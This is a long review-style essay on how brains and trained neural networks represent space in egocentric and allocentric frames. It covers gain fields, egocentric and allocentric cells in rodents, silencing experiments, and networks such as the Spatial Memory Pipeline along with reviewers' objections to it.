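Some neurons combine posture signals instead of treating each one separately, as a full set of basis functions would. Andersen and colleagues describe recordings in which about half of the parietal neurons with gain fields for eye position also had gain fields for head position, and the two rose in the same direction at a similar rate. These are compound gain fields, since the gain depends on a combination of signals, in this case roughly the sum of eye position and head position. For example, eyes 20° right with the head 10° left give about the same gain as eyes 10° right with the head straight.

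Pouget and Sejnowski reply that the brain needs to cover only the combinations that its actions depend on. A body-centred position is the sum of retinal, eye and head position, so neurons computing it can use the sum of eye and head position instead of each separately, which brings the number of units from 11⁶ back to 11⁴. But these neurons can't supply a head-centred position by themselves, because they don't separate eye position from head position. The population therefore supports fewer reference frames than it would in the pure theory, and researchers have to measure which ones.

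Planning a reach also requires the position of the hand. *Reaching activity in parietal area V6A of macaque* describes effects of gaze direction on reach-related activity in many regions, as one would expect if gain fields were widespread. In motor and premotor cortex, however, neurons' preferred directions shifted with the arm when monkeys made similar movements in different parts of the space in front of them. Averaged over the population, the shift roughly matched the arm's rotation. Andersen and colleagues take this to mean that these areas represent targets explicitly in arm-centred coordinates, since a gain field would have changed the strength of the response but not the preferred direction.

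*Neural Encoding of Direction and Distance across Reference Frames* reports that, during planning, one parietal and two premotor regions encoded a target's distance in both gaze-centred and body-centred terms, while other regions used only one. Because the analysis looked at patterns across whole regions, the result is equally compatible with basis functions and with separate groups of neurons for each frame within a region.

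Other neurons seem to use intermediate frames. *Motor-Related Signals in the Intraparietal Cortex Encode Locations in a Hybrid* contrasts a hybrid frame with the earlier view that response fields stay aligned with the eye and only their gain varies. That view rested on limited data. According to Pouget and Sejnowski, the original recordings in area 7a included full maps of the interaction between the two signals for only seven neurons.

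A unit in Zipser and Andersen's single hidden layer can't have a receptive field that shifts part of the way, because its peak can't move at all. Partial shifts are less of a problem for the basis-function theory, since Pouget and Sejnowski found in simulations that many kinds of nonlinear combination work, not only a bell curve times a sigmoid. But this flexibility means that finding an intermediate frame hardly tests the theory. Evidence against it would have to come from neurons that simply add the two signals or respond linearly to them.

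### Whether the eye signal is fast enough

All of these models need an accurate signal of eye position, and the eyes jump several times a second in movements called saccades. Suppose they jump from straight ahead to 20° right, and a light then flashes 5° to the right of the new centre of gaze. The light is 25° to the right of the head's midline. If the gain fields still reflect the old eye position, the population will place the light at 5°, an error of 20°, which is as large as the saccade.

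Xu, Karachi and Goldberg (2012), in *The postsaccadic unreliability of gain fields*, found this problem in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a neighbour of area 7a. They flashed a light at different times after a saccade and measured how eye position affected the response. The gain fields were unreliable for at least 150 milliseconds after the saccade, so they concluded that the motor system can't use a simple gain-field calculation to locate targets. According to *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion*, they suggested that gain fields might instead help recalibrate the brain's other signals about eye movements.

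Graf and Andersen (2014), in *Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons*, disputed this. They recorded 343 LIP neurons in two monkeys, several at a time. Each monkey fixated one of nine points on a grid, saw a target flash at one of the eight neighbouring points, remembered it for about 1.3 seconds, and then looked there in the dark. A statistical decoder used the neurons' spike counts to infer where the eyes had started, which way they would move and where they would end up. It could infer the final position before the saccade began, and was most accurate once the eyes had arrived. Graf and Andersen concluded that the signal is fast enough and that gain fields update almost instantly.

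The second conclusion doesn't follow from the decoding. Graf and Andersen explain that their decoder got the final position by combining the starting position with the saccade's direction. The neurons could carry both signals while their gain fields lagged behind. The experiments also measured different things. Xu and colleagues tested responses to a new flash, whereas the monkeys in the later study moved their eyes in darkness and saw nothing new until half a second after their eyes had settled.

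Stocks and Hamker (2025), in *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, built a model to see whether both results could be true. One population received a slow signal based on feedback about the eyes' position, with delays of 120 to 250 milliseconds after the saccade. The other received a corollary discharge, a copy of the command to move the eyes, which peaks around the time the saccade starts. A linear decoder tracked the eyes accurately through a 20° saccade. It did almost as well without the slow population, whose gain fields updated as late as those that Xu and colleagues had recorded.

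So late gain fields and accurate decoding can coexist, at least in a model designed to contain both signals. Stocks and Hamker add that their decoder would need new weights for a different saccade, and that it was trained on the true eye position, which the brain may not have. A decoder's success is therefore poor evidence that the brain reads eye position this way. The lag may also occur only in some areas. In area MST, which responds to visual motion, *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion* reports that the gain changed almost as soon as the eyes reached their new position.

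The brain might also avoid the conversion. If a remembered target is 20° to the right of gaze and the eyes move 10° towards it, subtracting the movement gives its new eye-centred position, 10° right, without a head-centred stage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Perisaccadic and attentional remapping of receptive fields*, studied neurons in LIP and the frontal eye fields whose receptive fields shift around the time of a saccade. They attribute the shifts to connections that a corollary discharge switches on, and report that such connections emerge in networks trained to update positions across saccades. Training on a related task can therefore produce a solution other than gain fields.

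### From egocentric views to world-aligned maps

None of the conversions so far reaches an allocentric frame. Converting to one requires a signal about how the head is oriented in the world, and Andersen and colleagues suggested looking for gain fields driven by the vestibular system, the organs of balance in the inner ear. *A neural-level model of spatial memory and imagery* (Bicanski and Burgess, 2018) describes a model based on a similar idea, in which head direction cells supply the gain.

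The model has two grids of wall detectors around a simulated agent. The egocentric grid is in the model's parietal cortex, and the world-aligned grid is made of boundary vector cells. Because each detector stands for a distance and a direction, converting between the grids only requires shifting directions by the agent's heading, not multiplying positions by the sine and cosine of the heading. For example, if all angles run clockwise, an agent facing east (90°) with a wall on its right (90°) has a wall to the south (180°).

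A circuit of 20 sublayers performs the shift. Bicanski and Burgess place it in the retrosplenial cortex, between the parietal areas and the memory system around the hippocampus. Each sublayer is a copy of the boundary vector cells that is most active at one heading, and the headings are 18° apart. When the agent faces north, the sublayer for north links "right" to "east", and when it faces south, another sublayer links "left" to "east". As with basis functions, the circuit needs extra cells to make the readout simple, in this case 20 copies of the map.

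The connections run both ways. During perception, the egocentric view drives the boundary vector cells, which drive the place cells, while the return connections work at 5% strength. During recall, the strengths are reversed. In one simulation, the agent came within 55 cm of an object, and the model linked the object's identity to the active place cells, the object's world-aligned vector and the agent's heading. After the agent moved away, activating the cell for the object's identity brought back the place and heading, which the circuit used to reconstruct a slightly blurred version of the agent's earlier view. When the researchers removed the head direction signal, the agent could still see objects but couldn't store their locations, and its older memories no longer produced a view. They compare this to the amnesia that follows damage to the brain circuit that contains head direction cells.

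Unlike Zipser and Andersen, Bicanski and Burgess set up the conversion circuit by hand and assume that the brain acquires it during development. Their simulations therefore show that the mechanism would work, but not that learning would produce it. The model also predicts egocentric cells for walls and for objects, as well as cells that are tuned to a wall or object in one compass direction and whose firing also depends on head direction. Hinman and colleagues' egocentric boundary cells match the prediction for walls, though an early report of them had already appeared.

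The cells in the conversion circuit would be hard to classify. Suppose a cell responds to walls in the east, but only when the animal faces roughly north. Whenever it fires, the wall is also on the animal's right, so an experimenter could equally describe it as an egocentric cell that head direction switches on and off. The two descriptions differ in their predictions only within the narrow range of headings at which the cell is active. When the animal turns from 10° left of north to 10° right of it, the wall direction that drives the cell best should rotate by 20° relative to the room if the tuning is egocentric, but stay in the east if the model is right.

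## Recordings of egocentric and allocentric cells in animals

Bicanski and Burgess's model requires egocentric cells, allocentric cells and an intermediate population that combines both kinds of tuning. Researchers have found candidates for all three in rats and mice. The direction of information flow between them is harder to establish, because an egocentric cell that helps build an allocentric map can have the same tuning as one that receives input from it.

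### Allocentric cells

Place cells are in the hippocampus. Grid cells are common in the medial entorhinal cortex, one of the main sources of input to the hippocampus. Head direction cells are more widespread. Bermudez-Contreras and colleagues list them in the anterior thalamus, the retrosplenial and parietal cortices, and several areas around the hippocampus.

Other allocentric cells have world-aligned vector codes. Boundary vector cells, which respond to walls, are in the subiculum, next to the hippocampus. *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum* (Lever, 2026) recounts their discovery and describes vector trace cells, a variety that also has a memory function. The medial entorhinal cortex has border cells, which fire right beside a wall.

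Høydal, Skytøen and colleagues (2019), in *Object-vector coding in the medial entorhinal cortex*, showed that many cells there fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, as boundary vector cells do for walls. Mice searched for crumbs in an empty box, then with a small tower on the floor, and then with the tower moved. The researchers mapped each cell's firing with the tower at the centre and the room's directions as axes. To count as an object-vector cell, a cell had to have similar maps for both tower positions. That similarity had to exceed both the 99th percentile of data with randomly jittered spike times and the cell's similarity to its own map from the empty box. In an early sample of 503 cells from eight mice, 98 passed. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* puts the share in the published data at about 15%, and *Visual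 stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells* describes these cells as about as numerous as grid cells.

Moving the tower shows that a cell's firing is tied to the tower, but not whether the cell's reference frame is egocentric or allocentric. If a cell fired whenever the tower was 20 cm to the mouse's left, the places where it fired would also move with the tower. So the researchers checked whether firing depended on the mouse's direction of movement relative to the tower. Only 3 of the 98 cells met the criterion for egocentric tuning, no more than expected by chance. The cells kept firing at their preferred vector even when the mouse faced away from the tower.

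Object-vector cells seem to take their axes from the same internal compass that head direction cells use. When mice moved to a second room, the cells' preferred directions could rotate, but their preferred distances stayed the same. Object-vector cells recorded together rotated together, along with grid cells and head direction cells. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* cautions that the comparison with other cell types is based on a small sample.

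Object-vector cells respond to almost any object. When Høydal and colleagues put two to six objects in the box at once, a cell's firing fields around the different objects typically differed from its median field by only about 4° in direction and 2.5 cm in distance. The cells responded as well to an object hung beyond the mouse's reach as to one on the floor, which suggests that vision drives much of the response. In darkness the fields became less precise but didn't disappear, perhaps because the mice used path integration.

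Because of this generality, an object-vector cell can't specify the animal's position by itself. In a box with three objects, a cell that fires 20 cm east of any object will fire in three places. Cells further along the pathway are more specific. *The dentate gyrus efficiently converges LEC and MEC inputs into multimodal, highly specific and reliable environmental representations* reports that many of the inputs from the medial entorhinal cortex to the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal system, respond to several objects, whereas object-tuned cells in the dentate gyrus usually respond to one.

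Høydal and colleagues also tested whether object-vector cells were boundary vector cells. Only 20 of 860 cells had a firing field that was within 10° of parallel to a wall of the box and at least 70% as long as the wall. Fourteen of these were also border cells, and only one of the other six had a field separated from the wall. When the researchers put a free-standing wall in the box, object-vector cells often responded at its ends instead of along its whole length. These cells therefore seem to encode vectors from prominent points, such as edges and corners.

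### Egocentric cells

Hinman and colleagues recorded their 171 egocentric boundary cells from four rats, in the dorsomedial striatum, a region that helps control actions. Each cell had to exceed the 99th percentile of time-shifted data and respond consistently in both halves of the recording. About nine of the 939 recorded cells would have passed the percentile test by chance, so chance alone cannot explain 171. Each rat contributed between 15 and 70 of the cells. Forty-nine of the 171 fired less, rather than more, when a wall was at their preferred bearing and distance.

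Egocentric boundary cells kept the same preferred bearing and distance when Hinman and colleagues lengthened the box's walls by 50 cm or put new patterns on three of them. These preferences also stayed the same from the moment a rat entered an unfamiliar box in an unfamiliar room. Place cells, by contrast, often change their firing fields when an animal moves to another environment, which neuroscientists call remapping. A code that stays the same across environments suits local skills that carry over to new rooms.

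Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Egocentric Coding of External Items in the Lateral Entorhinal Cortex*, found other egocentric cells tuned to the bearing of items around the animal, including objects, boundaries and, for some cells, goals. The lateral entorhinal cortex lies beside the medial entorhinal cortex, and both send signals to the hippocampus, but the two regions appear to use mainly different frames.

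LaChance and Hasselmo recorded from the postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices of the same six rats. Both regions receive visual input and send signals towards the hippocampus. They used the joint model described earlier and a comparison with shuffled data to classify cells, and found that 85 of 283 postrhinal cells and 210 of 519 retrosplenial cells were tuned to the egocentric bearing of the box's centre or walls.

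The retrosplenial and postrhinal cortices use different parts of the surroundings as their reference. In a square box, a cell that fires when a nearby wall is on the rat's left will fire along all four walls, with the rat facing a different way at each, so its firing should repeat every 90°. LaChance and Hasselmo found strong fourfold symmetry in 109 of the 210 retrosplenial cells but in only 6 of the 85 postrhinal cells. In an L-shaped box, a model based on nearby walls did relatively better for retrosplenial cells than it had in the square, while a model based on the centre of the whole layout did relatively better for postrhinal cells. Calling a cell egocentric specifies the origin and axes of its frame, but not what the cell locates in that frame.

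van Wijngaarden, Babl and Ito (2020), in *Entorhinal-retrosplenial circuits for allocentric-egocentric transformation of boundary coding*, studied the retrosplenial cortex with a stricter two-step test. They first looked for cells that fired around the edge of a square box. To do this, they compared each cell's rate map with a template in which all the firing lay in a ring along the walls, and calculated how much firing they would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A cell passed if this mismatch score was below the 1st percentile of shuffled data and it fired more than 0.5 spikes per second on average. They then tested whether these border cells also preferred walls at a particular bearing from the rat's head. Of 5,415 cells in eight rats, 485 were border cells, and 190 of those had egocentric tuning.

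| Region | Study | Rats | Cells | Test for egocentric tuning | Cells that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsomedial striatum | Hinman and colleagues | 4 | 939 | Bearing of walls, above 99th percentile of shifted data; stable across halves | 171 (18%) |
| Postrhinal cortex | LaChance and Hasselmo | 6 | 283 | Bearing improves a joint model; shuffle test | 85 (30%) |
| Retrosplenial cortex | LaChance and Hasselmo | 6 | 519 | Same as above | 210 (40%) |
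| Retrosplenial cortex | van Wijngaarden and colleagues | 8 | 5,415 | Ring-shaped firing along walls, then bearing above 95th percentile | 190 (3.5%) |

The percentages in the last two rows differ more than tenfold even though they describe the same region, probably mostly because the tests differed. van Wijngaarden and colleagues found 666 cells with directional tuning to walls, or 12% of the total, but most of them failed the ring test. They note that this makes their cells considerably different from those in an earlier retrosplenial study, which also described cells tuned to the direction of walls. The table's percentages can therefore be used to compare how egocentric two brain regions are only where one laboratory applied the same test to both.

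Humans seem to have egocentric cells too. In recordings from people navigating a virtual environment, some neurons were tuned to the egocentric direction of a point in that environment. Many of these neurons were in the parahippocampal cortex, the human counterpart of the rat's postrhinal cortex. LaChance and Hasselmo point out that people with parahippocampal damage mostly have trouble orienting themselves in new places, whereas people with retrosplenial damage have trouble using landmarks they already know. They connect this to their finding that postrhinal cells respond to the overall layout and retrosplenial cells to particular features.

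### Both frames in one region

The regions with egocentric cells also contain allocentric ones. Hinman and colleagues' striatal sample included 31 head direction cells and 19 cells with stable firing at particular places. In LaChance and Hasselmo's recordings, 34% of postrhinal cells and 24% of retrosplenial cells were tuned to head direction.

In 2025, *Allocentric and egocentric spatial representations coexist in rodent medial entorhinal cortex* reported both kinds of coding in the medial entorhinal cortex. An earlier study, described in Neuroscience News' *Knowing where the center of a space is helps inform spatial awareness*, found that 39% of cells in the neighbouring postrhinal cortex encoded the egocentric bearing of the arena's centre. Such cells were largely absent from the medial entorhinal cortex, which fitted the view that it holds a purely allocentric map. But finding few egocentric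 cells was weak evidence that there were none, because an electrode samples only a small part of a region. The known object-vector cells, for instance, all come from the superficial layers of the medial entorhinal cortex, while the cells that van Wijngaarden and colleagues traced from there to the retrosplenial cortex lie in the deep layers.

Many individual cells are tuned in both frames. LaChance and Hasselmo found that 60% of egocentric postrhinal cells and 33% of egocentric retrosplenial cells also depended on head direction. Their model multiplies the egocentric and head-direction effects, similar to the gain fields in parietal cortex.

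Cells tuned to both the rat's heading and the side on which the centre of the box lies could help convert between frames. In a hypothetical pair, cell A fires once per second at baseline. Its rate is multiplied by four when the rat faces north, and by four again when the centre of the box is on the rat's left. Cell B responds in the same way to facing south and to having the centre on the right.

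| Rat faces | Centre of the box is on the rat's | Rat's position in the box | Cell A | Cell B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Left | East side | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| North | Right | West side | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| South | Left | West side | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| South | Right | East side | 1 | 16 | 17 |

The two cells' firing rates add up to 17 whenever the rat is on the east side of the box and 8 whenever it is on the west side, so a cell that summed them would be allocentric. Neither cell's rate alone is enough to tell which side the rat is on, because each cell fires at very different rates on the east side depending on the rat's heading.

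This conversion works only because each cell multiplies the two effects. If each condition instead added three spikes per second, cell A would fire at 7, 4, 4 and 1 in the four rows and cell B at 1, 4, 4 and 7, so the sum would always be 8. LaChance and Hasselmo assumed multiplication in their model and used their selection procedure only to test which variables to include. Their results therefore show that many cells depend on both variables, but not that the cells multiply their effects.

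The example also shows how a cell with no direct tuning to position can look like a place cell. If the rat spends equal time in each row, cell A averages 8.5 spikes per second on the east side and 4 on the west. An ordinary rate map would show a preference for the east side, even though the cell's firing depends only on heading and egocentric bearing.

### Silencing one region while recording another

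In the simplest account of navigation, the brain turns egocentric sensory input step by step into an allocentric map. If so, the retrosplenial cortex, which has many egocentric cells, might supply input to the medial entorhinal cortex, which has many allocentric ones. The two regions connect in both directions, so van Wijngaarden and colleagues tested this by silencing each one while recording border cells in the other.

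In the first experiment, a virus injected into the medial entorhinal cortex made cells there fire less after the rat received a drug. Of 44 cells recorded near the injection site, 26 fired more slowly, at an average of 47% of their normal rate. The second experiment reversed the arrangement, with the virus in the retrosplenial cortex and electrodes in the medial entorhinal cortex.

The drug might have affected the retrosplenial cortex indirectly, through a third region, so the researchers also used light-sensitive proteins to target the connection itself. In one version, they shone light into the retrosplenial cortex to silence the ends of the fibres arriving from the medial entorhinal cortex. In the other, they used light to silence the entorhinal cells that send those fibres.

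The table shows average scores. For retrosplenial cells, the score is the mismatch with the ring template, so a higher number means worse border coding. The cutoff for counting as a border cell was 0.191. For entorhinal cells, the researchers used a standard border score, which is higher for better border coding.

| Silenced | Border cells recorded | Number of cells | Score before | Score during |
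|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medial entorhinal cortex, by drug | Retrosplenial | 102 | 0.181 | 0.186 |
| Entorhinal fibres in retrosplenial cortex, by light | Retrosplenial | 34 | 0.187 | 0.203 |
| Entorhinal cells projecting to retrosplenial cortex, by light | Retrosplenial | 141 | 0.184 | 0.192 |
| Retrosplenial cortex, by drug | Medial entorhinal | 83 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each method of silencing the medial entorhinal cortex made retrosplenial border coding significantly worse, while silencing the retrosplenial cortex did not measurably affect entorhinal border cells. Light had no effect on border coding in rats without the light-sensitive protein, so the light itself didn't cause the decline. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues concluded that the conversion is from allocentric to egocentric.

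Other tests in the same study support this interpretation. Retrosplenial border cells kept their tuning in darkness and after the researchers trimmed the rats' whiskers, which suggests that they don't get the bearing of a wall directly from the senses. When the researchers removed the walls and left only a drop at the edge of the floor, 17 of 25 cells still fired along the edge. The cells also responded to an added wall but not to a small object. Silencing the entorhinal input left head direction tuning in the retrosplenial cortex intact but disrupted cells there that fired at particular places. The retrosplenial cortex could therefore be getting position from the medial entorhinal cortex and head direction from elsewhere, such as the thalamus. Position and head direction together are enough to work out an egocentric bearing.

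The amount of border coding lost depended on the method. Silencing the fibres raised the average mismatch score from just under the classification cutoff to well above it, but the drug left the average below the cutoff. Neither method silenced the whole medial entorhinal cortex, so the experiment can't show how much border coding would survive without any entorhinal input. Most of the retrosplenial border cells also had no significant egocentric tuning, and the mismatch score measures only whether a cell fires along the walls. A higher score means that border coding got worse, but it doesn't measure changes in preferred bearing among the cells that had one.

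The lack of an effect in the other direction should also be interpreted cautiously. The drug slowed only some retrosplenial cells, and the researchers measured entorhinal border cells with a different score, which may be more or less sensitive. The rats also knew the box well, so silencing the retrosplenial cortex there wouldn't reveal whether it helps to build an allocentric map of a new place but is no longer needed once the map exists.

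Egocentric input could also reach the allocentric map through the postrhinal cortex, which sends dense connections to the medial entorhinal cortex. LaChance and Hasselmo suggest that postrhinal cells are a good source of input for grid cells because they are tuned to the overall layout. Grid cells hardly changed when the experimenters inserted walls to make the box L-shaped, as expected if their input doesn't depend much on nearby walls. The silencing results are therefore evidence against entorhinal border cells depending on the retrosplenial cortex, but they don't rule out other egocentric sources for the allocentric map.

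They also fit a second role for egocentric cells, turning a map into movement. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues found that the firing of retrosplenial border cells was related to the rat's next movement, unlike that of entorhinal border cells. The striatal cells may have a similar role. Hinman and colleagues note that the striatum receives input from the medial entorhinal, retrosplenial and parietal cortices but doesn't project directly back to them, so its egocentric cells are unlikely to be directly involved in building the allocentric map. They add that nobody knows whether those cells need the map, since the parietal cortex could supply egocentric information without it.

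### Limits of classifying single cells

Allocentric cells dominate in the hippocampus and medial entorhinal cortex, but egocentric cells occur both in areas that could supply the allocentric map and in areas that could use it. The recordings therefore don't show a single progression from egocentric to allocentric coding across regions, and a cell's reference frame isn't enough to tell whether the cell supplies the map or uses it.

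Whether a cell appears allocentric can depend on the recording conditions. In a box with one white card, LaChance and Hasselmo found head direction cells in the postrhinal, retrosplenial and medial entorhinal cortices, all of which would have been classed as allocentric from that recording alone. When a second card was added, the postrhinal cells fired in two opposite directions, while cells in the medial entorhinal cortex and a neighbouring area kept a single preferred direction. Retrosplenial cells with brief electrical pulses also kept one preferred direction, but those with longer pulses developed a second to varying degrees. The firing of some apparently allocentric cells therefore depended on where the animal saw the card.

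A cell can also lose a classification when its surroundings change. Of the 98 object-vector cells in the early sample, 38 qualified as head direction cells when the box was empty, but only 20 did when it contained an object.

Any cutoff also splits cells into groups that may not be distinct. LaChance and Hasselmo found that tuning strength for each variable varied continuously from none to strong, and they doubt that the cells that pass a test are distinct types. Passing a test is also weak evidence of what a cell contributes. When van Wijngaarden and colleagues applied their ring test to the part of the rat's cortex that processes whisker touch, 23 of 173 cells counted as border cells, a larger share than in the retrosplenial cortex. Those cells also fired near objects, so they were probably registering physical contact.

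Damage to a brain region can have wider effects than its cells' preferred frame would suggest. Kuruvilla, Wilson and Ainge (2020), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex lesions impair both egocentric and allocentric object–place associations*, found that rats with damage to the lateral entorhinal cortex, a region known for egocentric cells, had trouble remembering object locations in both frames. Allocentric memory may depend on egocentric cells to supply its contents, or the region may contribute something that both kinds of memory need, such as information about the objects themselves. Recordings of single cells can't distinguish these possibilities, because they show how each cell is tuned but not how the rest of the brain uses its output.

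## Spatial units in networks trained to predict views or track position

Researchers have also searched artificial networks for units that resemble place cells, grid cells, head direction cells and boundary cells, using the same rate maps and tuning curves as in animal studies. Unlike researchers recording from a rat, they know every signal the network received and what it was trained to do. In several well-known networks, either the input or the training target was already in world coordinates, so an allocentric unit there is weak evidence about which frame a network would adopt without being given those coordinates.

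### Path integration with world coordinates supplied

Path integration doesn't require an allocentric frame. Suppose an agent has to keep track of where it started. It could store the heading-relative vector h to the starting point, as steps to its right and steps ahead. When it moves d steps forward, it subtracts d from the second number, and when it turns anticlockwise through the angle a, it replaces h with R(−a)h. Alternatively, it could store its heading θ and its world position p, measured from the start. A turn then adds a to θ, and a forward move changes p to

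p + d(−sin θ, cos θ)

Both agents can get home, the first without needing a compass direction and the second without rotating its stored position as it travels. A network rewarded only for returning home could learn either method, but one that has to output p must compute world coordinates.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrent units, which feed back into one another and so carry information from one moment to the next. The network received a simulated animal's speed and compass direction of movement, and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates over 500 time steps. The inputs and outputs were therefore both in the world's frame, and the network never had to work out which way the animal faced. Because each output was a weighted sum of the units' activities, successful training guaranteed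 that a linear probe could read world position from those activities.

Training didn't specify what individual units should do, and the units developed several spatial patterns of activity. Some were active at regularly spaced spots, some in bands parallel to a wall, and some along one wall. Most of the others had stable but irregular patterns. In a square arena, the regular spots tended to form a rectangular lattice, while in hexagonal and triangular arenas they came closer to the hexagonal pattern of real grid cells. Rats' grid cells usually keep the hexagonal pattern even in a square box. Cueva and Wei suggest that this may be because laboratory rats have experienced rooms of other shapes. Raising rats in a single square environment could test this idea.

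The units also developed in an order resembling that in rats. Border units appeared early in training and grid-like units later. In rat pups, border cells are present about two weeks after birth and grid cells mature at about four weeks.

The border units are named for the shape of their maps, and the name can mislead. This network had no sight or touch. Walls affected it only through the simulated animal's route, because the simulation chose a new direction whenever the current one would have taken the animal out of the arena. A boundary vector cell would gain a second field beside an extra wall placed in the middle of the arena, but a unit in this network could register that wall only as a change in the animal's movements. The unit's map is better described as a position code for one edge of the arena than as a vector to a wall.

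*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that received forward speed and turning speed but not heading, so it had to work out heading by adding up turns. It was trained to predict the activities of simulated place cells and head direction cells, both of which are allocentric. The network developed grid-like units without being trained to reproduce grid cells, but its training targets already used an allocentric frame.

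### How the target's encoding can produce a grid

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, objected that even the lattice depends on how researchers encode the target. They can write the same position as two coordinates or as the activity of many simulated place cells, and those cells can have fields of different shapes. These targets contain the same information but can lead to different units.

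Some Fourier analysis shows why the shape of the field could matter. Suppose simulated place cells cover the floor evenly, and the network has too few units to reproduce every detail of their activity. It does best by capturing the spatial waves that account for most of the variation. If each field is a single Gaussian bump of width σ, the amplitude of a wave with wave number k (2π divided by its wavelength) is proportional to

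exp(−σ²k²/2)

This is largest at k = 0, so the broadest waves dominate and no particular period stands out. Now suppose each field is a narrow bump of width σ₁ minus a wider bump of width σ₂ with the same total volume. The amplitude becomes

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

which is zero at k = 0 and peaks where

k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

With widths of 10 cm and 20 cm, k is about 0.096 per centimetre, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 65 cm. Three such waves oriented 60° apart add up to a hexagonal pattern with peaks about 75 cm apart. By choosing the two widths, the researcher favours a particular grid spacing before training begins.

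A reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, argues that a mathematical theory of pattern formation predicts which encodings should produce grids. This answers the charge that the successes are arbitrary, but explaining the brain's grid cells this way still requires showing that they learn from signals shaped like the targets that produce grids. In recent work on grid codes, *Vector Quantization in the Brain* (2025) cites both papers, and *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites the objection.

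A unit can also have a striking spatial map even if the network doesn't rely on it. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells* (2023) attributes path integration in simulated agents to units other than the grid-like ones.

The argument about encodings concerns the lattice more than the reference frame, because coordinates and place-cell fields are both functions of world position. Researchers could test how much the frame depends on the target by training one copy of a network to output p and another to output h, both with the same speed and turning signals as input. They would need egocentric maps to examine the second copy. For example, if a unit tracked how many steps ahead the starting point lay, and the agent faced every direction equally often at each place, the unit's ordinary rate map would be flat because positive values at one heading would cancel negative values at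 the opposite heading.

### The Spatial Memory Pipeline

In *A model of egocentric to allocentric understanding in mammalian brains*, Uria and colleagues trained a network, the Spatial Memory Pipeline, without world coordinates in either the input or the target. The network received images from a simulated agent's viewpoint and signals about the agent's own movements, and it had to predict the images. Both inputs are egocentric, because an image shows what is ahead of the agent and a turning signal describes a change relative to the agent's previous heading.

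The pipeline has three recurrent modules and a memory divided into slots. Each slot pairs a stored view with a state for each module. As the agent moves, the modules update their states, and their joint activity reactivates the slots whose stored states match best. The views in those slots are the network's prediction. At each time step, there is also a 10% chance that the current image reactivates slots and their stored states feed back to correct the modules. Without these corrections, small errors in adding up movements would accumulate.

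Predicting views can teach a network to track heading without direction labels. Suppose an agent faces a door, turns 90° left and sees a window. If it turns another 270° left, it will face the door again. To predict the door, the network has to keep a running total of the turns and treat 360° as 0°. That total is a heading measured from an arbitrary zero, and the corrections tie the zero to the door and window.

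The modules differed in their self-motion input and in the responses they developed. One contained head direction units, another egocentric boundary units and a third boundary vector units, and some responses resembled those of place cells. Position and heading could both be decoded from the modules' activity. The third module, whose responses Uria and colleagues call allocentric, received no self-motion input. It depended on corrections and on gradual change in what an agent sees.

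This is much better evidence than the path-integration networks provide that an allocentric code can arise from egocentric signals. But the result depended partly on the division into modules. When Uria and colleagues gave a single module all the velocity signals, it didn't develop the full range of responses. Their abstract describes predicting visual inputs as sufficient for these responses to appear, which is true only for an architecture that already separates the signals.

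Uria and colleagues then gave the network's output to agents that learned from rewards. These agents could reuse what they had learned in one environment and adapt quickly to unfamiliar ones. The researchers contrast this with existing reinforcement learning methods and attribute the quick transfer to the spatial responses. Other information in the same units could explain the transfer equally well, since the units also carry signals that no tuning curve captures.

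### What eLife's reviewers objected to

The journal eLife published an evaluation of the preprint with two anonymous reviews. The evaluation called producing absolute coordinates from agent-centred information a significant contribution, but both reviewers doubted parts of the argument.

The second reviewer proposed testing the explanation of transfer by replacing each unit with an artificial one whose activity depended only on the original unit's tuning curve. If the agents performed as well as before, the spatial tuning would be enough; otherwise, the original units must have supplied something else. The reviewer also couldn't tell how the preprint had calculated the activity maps of the memory slots, and asked what the third module added to prediction or to learning from rewards. Without a comparison showing this, the module's main contribution might be to make the network look more like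 a hippocampus.

The reviewer also wanted to see networks trained with different rates of correction, from 1% to 100% of time steps. If an image corrected the network at every step, the network could recognise each view as it came and might not need a compass. The allocentric responses could depend on the correction rate, which the preprint fixed at 10% and didn't vary.

For head direction, Uria and colleagues fed the network 512 images from its training environment as corrections and examined the states it settled into. The reviewer pointed out that they hadn't checked whether each state matched the direction the camera faced when the image was taken. A more demanding test would be to show the network an image that contradicts its current heading and track how it resolves the conflict.

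The first reviewer raised biological objections. Rat pups have a rudimentary head direction signal before their eyes open, so the signal can't come from predicting images. Head direction cells also mature more than a week before boundary vector cells. A developing brain could therefore use head direction cells to build the boundary vector code, as the circuit in *A neural-level model of spatial memory and imagery* does, and would not need to learn the two independently.

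Since the modules learn independently and in parallel, damage to the head direction units or the egocentric boundary units should also leave the boundary vector units intact. This is a risky prediction, which the preprint didn't emphasise. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* suggests that egocentric boundary cells help translate egocentric coordinates into allocentric ones, which would count against the prediction. The first reviewer thought it very unlikely that boundary vector cells could function without head direction cells, partly because the two rotate together when the environment changes.

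The rotation alone isn't decisive, though, because the pipeline's modules share memory slots. If a landmark moves, the new image reactivates slots whose stored states reset all three modules at once, so they could rotate together without exchanging signals. Darkness would be a harder test. The third module receives no self-motion input, so without images to correct it, it can't track the agent and its wall code should fail. Object-vector cells in mice become less precise in the dark but keep their fields. If boundary vector cells do the same, the pipeline would need an extra connection to explain it.

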